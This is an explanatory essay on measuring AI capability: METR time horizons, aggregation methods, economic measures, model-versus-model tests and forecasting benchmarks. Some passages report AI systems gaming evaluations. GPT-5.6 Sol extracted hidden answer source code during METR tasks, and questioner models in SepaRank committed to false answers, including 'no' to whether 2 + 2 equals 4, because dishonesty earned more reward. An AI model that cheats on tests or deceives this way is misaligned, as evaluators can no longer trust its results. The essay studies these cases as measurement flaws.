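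Penalizing a weakness is reasonable, but the size of the penalty is partly arbitrary. GPT-5's zero for storing memories would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with one-millionth, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gets 16%. Using one ten-thousandth would give about 25%, and one hundred-millionth about 10%. Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18%. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on two different tests to agree.

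A vote across domains can fail to produce a winner. If mathematics ranks three systems A, B, C, writing ranks them B, C, A, and memory ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two domains to one. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, produces a three-way tie. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings always meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

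The result of a vote can also change when someone adds more tests of the same kind. If two more mathematics tests ranked the systems in the table in the same order as the existing one, A would beat C by three votes to two and win. Balduzzi and colleagues introduced *Nash averaging* to avoid this problem, in the same 2018 paper that proposed the multidimensional Elo. The method sets up a game in which one player picks a system and tries to get a high score, while the other picks a domain and tries to keep the score low. Both players can choose at random, and the probabilities that work best for the second player become the weights of the domains.

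For the three systems in the table, the weights are zero for mathematics, two-thirds for writing and one-third for memory. B and C tie at 73, and A gets 57. Extra copies of a test split its weight, so they don't change the result. But mathematics gets no weight because putting all the weight on the other two domains keeps scores lower, so A gets no credit for the one ability in which it is far above the human baseline.

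## Human working time as a unit of capability

Points on a mathematics test and a writing test aren't comparable, but people need time for both. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a paper from the AI evaluator METR, proposed using that time to measure AI capability because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that it is expected to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%.

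### From timed experts to a horizon

METR first pays people to do each task and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task's length is (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours. Where there are no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

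The model then tries each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch AI's index. METR fits *h* and α to the model's results. The chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope α controls how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^α.

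Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks that take people 30 minutes and 20% of those that take eight hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so *h* is halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(0.5 × 8) = 2 hours. The odds are four times higher on a task four times shorter than *h*, so α is 1. The model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be just over a minute, but METR doesn't report that level because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

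A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. When GPT-5's estimated horizon was a little over two hours, it always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

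The tasks are self-contained, and the people who do them have little background knowledge of the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project well might need much less time.

### How fast horizons have grown

The January 2026 task suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* has 228 tasks, up from 170. Of these, 31 take eight hours or longer, up from 14, but METR had human times for only five of the 31. The first five rows of the table below come from that release. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

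| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

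The Opus 4.6 figures are from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and those for Mythos Preview from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, which is growth of 3.6 times a year. If the trend line starts in 2023, the doubling time is 131 days, or 7 times a year, and if it starts in 2024, it is 89 days, or 17 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the new suite, put recent growth at about ten times a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing power.

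Some of the apparent speed came from the new tasks. On the old suite, the last two doubling times were 165 and 109 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

### Running out of long tasks

Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated. Because so few long tasks constrain the estimates, Opus 4.6 has a higher upper limit than Mythos Preview, even though its estimate is lower.

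In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours and doubted that METR could build enough new tasks to check it.

Later evaluations support that doubt. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved, but it misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success.

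GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem that month. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon then depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. Suppose a model solves half of all eight-hour tasks honestly and gets the right output on another 20% by cheating. Its horizon is eight hours if cheating counts as failure. Counting cheating as success raises its score on those tasks to 70% and, with a slope of 0.6, its horizon to about 33 hours.

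By November METR was also relying on other kinds of evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and added that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

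METR's time horizon update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks extend the scale for work that a program can check, but the open-ended tasks suggest that the same time horizon wouldn't apply to work that needs judgement.

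### How far the estimate can move

With so few long tasks, the estimate for a strong model depends on the shape of the curve. In March METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways:

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
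| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes oddly lowers its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve fairly flat. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of roughly 0.6, so the curve gives it a 98% chance on a one-minute task and 30% on a 48-hour one. Without the easy failures, the curve falls more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles. Lewis attributes this to the mix of short and long tasks, which need curves of different steepness.

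The correction for errors is large because task lengths are uncertain. About 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest task lengths are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR stresses that the size of this correction is very uncertain.

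The drop on private tasks comes mostly from a few public machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems. All five results are inside the original interval, though the last is at its lower end.

Errors in the human times affect the growth rate much less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with different treatments of the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. The growth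 rate could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

A tenfold increase in human working time also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the shape of this relationship from the data. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line did. Leading models passed through the 2 to 30 minute range around 2024, so some of the rapid growth in time horizons in that period probably reflects the tasks rather than faster progress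 in the models.

### Past the human range

A horizon is measured by how long people take to do the tasks, so if METR had hired people who worked twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors at tasks that came up in maintaining METR's code. The contractors aren't the best in the world, so a long horizon doesn't make a model superhuman in the strict sense.

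By this method, the contractors' own 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, because they failed or gave up on many of the longer tasks. Task lengths are based only on successful attempts, so one person who finishes a task in ten hours can make it a ten-hour task even if three others failed. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model is eight times as good as the contractors.

Some tasks have no human completion time. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. The answer could be 50 years or never, and if it is never, *t* is infinite and the task cannot be plotted on the curve. Experts can estimate the time for a task that nobody has finished, but they seem to have no basis for an estimate if nobody could finish it.

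The horizon can also become infinite before a system is superhuman. A system that succeeded 70% of the time on tasks of any length would have an infinite 50% horizon, because its success rate would never fall to 50%, and no 80% horizon, because it would never reach 80%. An expert might still do better on every task. The horizon also couldn't distinguish a system that could do whatever people can, given enough time, from one that was far better than people, since neither would have a finite horizon. The unit only works for systems whose success rate falls faster with task length than people's does.

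A time horizon that doubles every few months never becomes infinite, so if AI systems ever match people on tasks of every length, their horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses this argument for faster growth. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the group has also called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the faster growth would begin.

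### Exponential in hours, linear in ability?

Lewis's main objection is that human time may itself grow exponentially with difficulty. Someone who knows the times tables answers 7 × 8 in a second. A long multiplication may take a minute, and an exam question for doctoral students may take the same person weeks of study. Suppose that each extra unit of difficulty makes a task take ten times as long, and each extra unit of ability makes it ten times quicker:

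log₁₀ *t* = difficulty − ability of the person timed

The model's horizon *h* is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model solves in half of its attempts. By this formula, log₁₀ *h* is the difficulty of those tasks minus a constant. If the difficulty the model can handle rises by one unit a year, its horizon grows tenfold a year, so linear growth in ability produces exponential growth in the horizon.

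Lewis has some evidence for this. Psychologists find that the times people take on many tests are spread fairly evenly around a typical value on a logarithmic scale, and METR's contractors show a similar pattern. The share of METR's tasks that the best models solve has also risen in roughly straight lines, by about six percentage points with each doubling of the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's work is also consistent with this, at least outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes. This evidence doesn't prove that ability grows linearly, because percentage points and units of statistical difficulty needn't be equal steps of ability.

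Treating hours as a measure of ability gives strange results, however. After the March correction, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. The 426-minute gain is larger than the entire gain from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but few people who used both models would say the improvement was that large.

The best reply is that a horizon can be worth knowing even if it doesn't measure ability. Employers pay for working time, and a model that can take on week-long projects is useful in ways that a model limited to one-day projects isn't, whatever the difference in their ability. The exponential trend is also a real finding, because METR doesn't use release dates to calculate horizons, so its method doesn't force them to double at a steady rate. An exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line. This supports the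 claim that the length of software tasks AI systems can do has grown exponentially, but extending that claim to their ability requires another assumption, which Lewis gives good reasons to doubt.

The horizon should be interpreted carefully even as a measure of usefulness, because it can grow much more than output does. Lewis notes that as the horizon rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software developers went from finding that AI slowed them by 20% to finding, with many caveats, that it sped them up by up to 20%.

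Data from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) predicted models' 80% horizons from their values on the Epoch index and compared the predictions with horizons that OpenAI and Google had reported for their internal work. The predictions were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September, Naam predicted 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes.

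The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. Some of the requests in the companies' data may also have been impossible, which would sharply lower the 80% horizon, an objection Naam responds to. Still, gaps this large are strong evidence against using the METR chart to estimate AI performance on everyday work. METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

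### Beating *n* people who have time *t*

Two years before METR's paper, the researcher Richard Ngo proposed a definition of AGI based on human time. A system is a *t-AGI* if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time *t*. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts given a minute to answer a question or look over a page of text, and a one-month AGI those given a month to write a report or build a program.

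METR asks whether a model can finish a task that takes people a given time. Ngo asks whether its result is better than what people produce in that time, so the comparison also works for tasks that nobody finishes, such as writing the best possible novel. Ngo's definition is harder to test, because someone has to judge which result is better and because it covers most cognitive tasks, while METR's tasks are mainly software-related. It requires beating most experts, not all of them, so even a one-year AGI needn't be superhuman in the strict sense.

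Ngo extended the idea to groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats *n* experts working together for time *t*, and a superintelligence is roughly a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year. At 2,000 working hours each, that is 16 trillion hours of labour. Unlike IQ and percentiles, which stop at the best individual, this scale can define superintelligence in terms of human work.

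People and time aren't interchangeable, though. Eight billion people could search a desert in a day, but they couldn't finish a year-long chain of experiments any sooner if each experiment depended on the last. A group's results also depend on how its members cooperate. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an internet chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. A few grandmasters working together might have done better against him. Nobody could run the eight-billion-person comparison, so the definition helps explain what superintelligence means but can't be used to score a particular system.

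### The lead of the best over the typical

The AI Futures Project uses differences in ability between people as its unit of capability. It defines artificial superintelligence as a system that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the typical professional. It defines an earlier milestone the same way, but only for AI research and with the researchers at a leading AI company as the comparison group.

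This definition has an advantage over time horizons because it needs no task length and sets a definite point above the best person. But "twice the lead" makes sense only on a scale where differences are meaningful. If a typical chess professional is rated 2,500, the human record of 2,882 is a lead of 382 points, so a superintelligent player would need a rating of 2,882 + 2 × 382 = 3,646.

The same rule gives a different answer if the scale is Bradley–Terry strength, the quantity behind Elo ratings. A lead of 382 points makes the record holder about nine times as strong as the typical professional. If the professional has a strength of 1, the record holder's lead is 8, and the threshold for superintelligence is 9 + 2 × 8 = 25, or a rating of about 3,060. The two scales predict the same game results, but their thresholds are nearly 600 rating points apart. AI research and medicine have no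 agreed scale, so the rule can't yet measure a large lead in those fields, only describe it.

### What the work is worth

Researchers can also use money to add up different kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI launched in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, including product designs, animations, games and data analysis. On average, the freelancers took 29 hours and charged about $630 per project. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

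At launch, the best system, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. These paid less than average, so it would have earned about $1,700 of the $144,000 total, or 1.2%. The time horizons METR measured were already several hours by then. Many of the freelance projects took longer than that, and they often required a system to check how a video, drawing or 3D model looked, which METR's software tasks seldom do.

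Real clients wrote the requests in the index, so its tasks are less artificially neat than METR's. Like GDPval, it compares AI systems with ordinary professionals, and its pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

Willingness to pay has no such ceiling. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress because they measure things people already care about. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much they value it, but not how much more capable the new model is.

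But prices depend on much besides capability. Suppose that an AI system can do a $1,000 translation and costs $5 to run. If only one company has such a system, it can charge almost $1,000. If five companies have one, competition may push the price close to $5, and revenue collapses even though the translations are as good as before. Revenue can also exaggerate differences in capability. A trading program that is slightly better than its rivals may earn nearly all the profit, just as a football star can earn far more than an average professional who is only slightly less skilled.

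Money remains a usable unit of capability after human working time stops being one, because buyers can pay for things that no person could produce at any wage. But a cure for a common cancer might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and an equally difficult cure for a rare one far less, because fewer people need it.

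## Tests that need no human answer key

Most of the measures so far depend on people who can write hard enough questions and recognise good answers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways people could lose this ability as models improve. They may be unable to write questions that challenge the best models, to confirm a proposed answer key is right, or to evaluate a long answer as a whole. They may also be unable to tell whether models fail a question because it is hard or because it is ambiguous, in which case labels like "easy" and "hard" mean nothing. Just one of these conditions may be enough to stop ordinary benchmarks from measuring progress.

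Researchers have tried several ways to test models without a human answer key. They can use models to test each other, or look for contradictions between a model's answers, which can reveal mistakes. Later events or a checkable proof can also settle some questions that nobody could answer beforehand.

### Attacking each other's answers

Marro and colleagues replace the answer key with a contest between models in which people judge only narrow claims of error, not whole answers. Verifying a 50-page proof may take weeks, but if a critic claims that line 12 divides by zero, anyone who knows some algebra can check that line.

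In each round, one model, the author, writes a question and its own answer for another model, the answerer. The answerer may challenge that answer or the wording of the question, and a successful challenge removes the question, so authors can't win with questions that have no good answer. The answerer then writes its own answer, and the author either accepts it or points to a specific mistake. If they disagree, each can argue its case for up to five turns before the remaining models vote on the claim. If the vote isn't unanimous, a person decides. The answerer loses if it gives no answer or if the author's claim of error is upheld.

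The results go into a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each question is an opponent:

P(answerer wins) = σ(β − α − δ)

Here β is the answerer's strength, α is the general difficulty of the author's questions, and δ is the extra difficulty of this particular question. If β is 3, α is 1 and δ is 0.5, the answerer's chance of winning is σ(1.5), or 82%. As in item response theory, the difficulties come from the results, not from human labels.

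Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, in 44 areas of mathematics. Of 2,464 pairings of a question with an answering model, 1,897 produced a usable result. The models that wrote the questions accepted 1,201 answers and disputed 618, and in the other 78 cases the answering model gave up. The voting models settled all but 44 of the disputes. People spent about 90 hours judging 186 claims, roughly half an hour each, including claims from pilot runs and disputes about the questions themselves.

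The ratings put DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro close together at the top and GPT-3.5 last. The rank correlations between the ratings and scores on three mathematics contests were between 0.82 and 0.85. Ratings fitted to some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the results on the others, compared with 65% for a base-rate prediction.

These are good results for a test without an answer key, but the models spanned three years of rapid progress, so almost any reasonable mathematics test would have ranked them similarly. Within the top group, each model won on 84% to 100% of the questions that the other three had written. GPT-5.2 wrote the hardest questions, and the other three models won on every question that Gemini 3 Pro wrote. The test was therefore close to saturation among the best models, which are the most important ones to tell apart.

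A perfect record doesn't prove that every answer was right, because an answer counts as correct if its critic fails to show an error. A misconception that all the leading models share could therefore go unnoticed. Marro and colleagues accept this and define correctness relative to the available critics, so an answer that counts as correct now may fail against a better critic later.

They also tested whether a weak model can judge stronger ones, since people may soon have to judge models more capable than themselves. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human verdict on 57 of 61 claims, slightly more often than GPT-5.2 did. This suggests that judging a narrow claim is much easier than solving the problem. The rankings barely changed when models replaced the human judges, but people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 results, so new verdicts on those could hardly have changed the order.

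The method works only in subjects where a wrong answer contains a specific, checkable mistake. Mathematics and programming mostly meet this condition, but fiction may not, because a novel can be dull without any single line that proves it.

Writing hard questions is also a different skill from answering them. *MathDuels* (2026), a similar contest in which models write and solve mathematics problems, found that the two abilities are only partly correlated. Marro and colleagues rate the two separately for this reason and warn against treating α as a general measure of capability.

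### Rewarding questions that divide the others

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues introduced SepaRank in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (2026). One model writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Several other models then each report a probability that the committed answer is "yes", and no judge is involved.

The questioner's reward is the variance of the reported probabilities. The variance is 0.15 if three models report 90% and two report 10%, but zero if all five report 50%. The questioner therefore earns little or nothing for a question that every model answers easily or that none can answer.

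The answering models get a Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0. Lower is better. This is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected score. Suppose a model thinks there is a 70% chance of "yes". Reporting 70% gives an expected score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

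Reporting 100% gives 0.30 and reporting 50% gives 0.25, so exaggerating and hedging both cost something.

Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five companies. They ran ten games of 20 rounds with questions written as short computer programs, and ten more with questions in ordinary language. In every round, each model wrote one question for five of the others. Scores for asking and answering counted equally toward a model's total. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 came first and second in both versions, and GPT-4o-mini came last. The totals correlated at 0.94 with the models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks.

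That correlation is encouraging, but it comes from a range of ability where people can still write the answer key, so it can't show that SepaRank would keep ranking models correctly beyond that range. The models also had little or no time to reason, which probably explains why Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did unusually badly.

A more serious flaw is that SepaRank rewards questioners for lying. The answering models have to predict the answer the questioner committed to, which need not be the true one. In the program version, 87% of the commitments matched what the program returned, but the false ones earned 2.4 times the reward of the true ones. A false commitment may separate models that work out the program's output from models that suspect a trick. GPT-5.5 had the highest score and was the least honest questioner. Claude Opus 4.8 was honest 97.5% of the time, usually added helpful comments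 to its programs, and placed lower than expected.

In a variant where models could reason and see who was asking, one model asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no" as the answer. On a later question from that model, Qwen 3.7-Max reported 50% because it considered the questioner unpredictable. This was sensible play, but it means the test measures skill at predicting the questioner more than knowledge of the subject. When the questions are about programs, running the programs is an easy way to find and reject false commitments. Checking the answers to ordinary questions would require bringing back a judge.

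Questioners can also earn rewards with questions that only separate the weakest models from the rest, which doesn't help rank the strongest. Han and colleagues suggest choosing stronger models as answerers more often, so that only questions that separate those models would earn high rewards.

### When the AI sets the exam

SepaRank gives no credit for a question that no model can answer, because asking one doesn't necessarily show any ability. For example, a child can ask "What number am I thinking of?", which is impossible to answer reliably.

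A subtler technique uses multiplication. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a lifetime. An examiner who starts with the primes needs no other advantage to set a problem that no mathematician can solve and then prove the answer is right.

The essay *Measuring ASI* proposes that an AI prove it is superintelligent by setting people an exam. In the original version, human experts must be unable to answer the questions even with existing tools, the answers must be easy to verify once revealed, and the AI must have the key. According to the essay, any system that could write such an exam is "obviously an ASI", an artificial superintelligence. The main difficulty with this proposal is that the multiplication trick meets all three conditions.

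The essay describes two models' attempts at the task in February 2026, both of which relied on hidden information. Gemini 3.1 Pro's puzzle was to find a 20-word sentence it had made up, given the first letter of each word and some totals calculated from the letters. Claude Opus 4.6's puzzle was to find the rule behind a list of ten words. The rule it later gave as the answer failed on the first word, and it wrote that it couldn't reliably serve as its own answer key.

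A condition added later requires the AI to be able to solve its own exam without the key. This rules out the multiplication trick, because a fresh copy of the AI that hadn't seen the primes couldn't solve the problem either. But the exam then only tests whether the AI can solve problems that people can't, and having the AI write the questions adds little.

A system that passed such a test wouldn't necessarily be a superintelligence. When AlphaFold was new, it could have passed an exam on the shapes of proteins that nobody had yet mapped, with laboratory experiments to confirm the answers, but it could do almost nothing else. People may also have failed to answer a question only because they never seriously tried.

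### Contradictions between answers

Researchers can sometimes show that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. If the model also gives Argentina less than a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage.

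Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned such contradictions into money. They asked a model about a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations:

| Event | Model's probability |
|---|---|
| Return from −1 up to 0 | 40.00% |
| Return from 0 up to 1 | 38.33% |
| Return from −1 up to 1 | 81.67% |

The first two events together make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to its 81.67%, but they add up to 78.33%. Suppose the model has to trade at these prices, with each bet paying $1 if its event happens. A trader buys bets on the two narrow ranges from the model for 78.33 cents in total and sells it a bet on the wide range for 81.67 cents. If the return is between −1 and 1, the trader collects $1 and pays out $1. Otherwise, no bet pays out. The trader keeps 3.34 cents either way.

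A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a profit. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities contradict each other. The largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked therefore measures how inconsistent a set of forecasts is, even before the stock market opens. In this example it is about 1.1 cents, because the profit is spread over three $1 bets. Across 15 models, the average ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar.

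Consistency checks also work on systems that are already superhuman. In a chess position without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change either side's chances, so an engine should give both versions the same evaluation. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on rotated and reflected versions of 200,000 such positions. On its scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in about 180 cases. In another test, Leela recommended a move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. The move allowed White to force checkmate, and after it was played, Leela's estimate fell to zero.

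Strong amateurs can verify these contradictions even though they would lose to Leela. But the contradictions are rare, and they became roughly three to seven times rarer when Leela searched eight times as many positions. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many by looking for them deliberately instead of at random. As systems improve, finding them may require a strong AI.

### Consistent and wrong

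A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. Finding no contradictions proves much less. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly consistent. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues note in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) that answering 50% to every question passes several of their checks, including the one that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. But a forecaster who did this would also give a team a 50% chance each of winning, drawing and losing a match, which is a contradiction because the chances add up to 150%. A wide range of checks is therefore harder to pass than a few.

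An AI judge can also be consistent without being informative, if it gives every submission the same verdict. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, had models grade each submission four times. As a judge, GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent on whether submissions passed the first two of three hurdles, because it decided every time that they had not.

In practice, more consistent models tend to be more accurate. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that the correlation depended heavily on the type of consistency check. On one set of questions, scores on a check based on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting accuracy. On another set, models whose probabilities for an event and its opposite came closer to adding up to 100% were, if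 anything, less accurate. General improvement can explain much of the overall pattern, because better models are usually both more consistent and more accurate.

The link between consistency and accuracy weakens when developers aim directly for consistency. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, which made the forecasts more consistent on the targeted checks but not reliably more accurate. In Yuan, Alur and colleagues' *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), one comparison method removed every measured contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their own method trained a model to reconcile related forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them. It removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure, and improved the Brier score by 9%.

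Checks are still useful for finding individual answers that deserve suspicion. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for a probability directly and then for the probabilities needed to calculate it. For example, a model might give a 60% chance that a news source is careful, a 90% chance that its report is true if it is careful, and a 50% chance if it isn't. The report should then have a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% chance of being true. On average, the direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within two percentage points of the calculated ones. Within every model, larger gaps between the two answers were associated with larger errors, partly because two estimates that are far apart can't both be near the truth. When the two answers differed widely, the direct one was usually less accurate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the calculated one had the larger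 average error for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Consistency checks also have a ceiling, which a model reaches when its answers contain no contradictions. Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) already did very well on two simple checks. Asking about more events, with more logical connections between them, makes the test harder without requiring expert knowledge. But a model that passed the hardest version could still be a poor forecaster.

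Comparing two models' answers gives a similar limit. If they disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one has made ten or more mistakes and can't have scored above 90%. If they agree on every question, the comparison rules out nothing, since both could be right on all 100 or wrong on all 100. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) develops this reasoning for tests with a fixed set of answers.

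### Letting events decide

Forecasts can be scored against what later happens, so nobody has to write an answer key. If the event hasn't happened yet, its outcome also can't leak into a model's training data. In principle, this method can score a forecaster who is far better than any person, because a correct prediction counts as correct even if every expert thought it absurd.

The usual comparison group is *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In early results from ForecastBench, a continually updated test, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better) and the general public had 0.121, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). The best models scored 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on questions from prediction markets.

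Models have improved since then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 projection that models would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues described the best AI forecasting systems as competitive with expert human forecasters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026) still mentions a gap between models and superforecasters, but it relies on studies from 2025. The best systems therefore seem roughly level with human experts rather than superhuman.

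*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on forecasting all 104 matches. None had a better Brier score than the betting market. The market combines the judgement of many people with money at stake, so failing to beat it doesn't show that the models are worse forecasters than the best individual.

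The models also placed a virtual $100 bet on each match. They had the same favourite in 92% of matches, but their returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. Luck could explain much of that spread, because at even odds chance typically moves the return on 104 bets by about ten percentage points in either direction.

Small differences in forecasting skill take a long time to detect. Suppose each event in a set has a true probability of 80%. A perfect forecaster says 80% and gets an average Brier score of 0.16, while a forecaster who says 70% gets 0.17. A gap of 0.01 typically becomes statistically significant only after about 250 independent questions.

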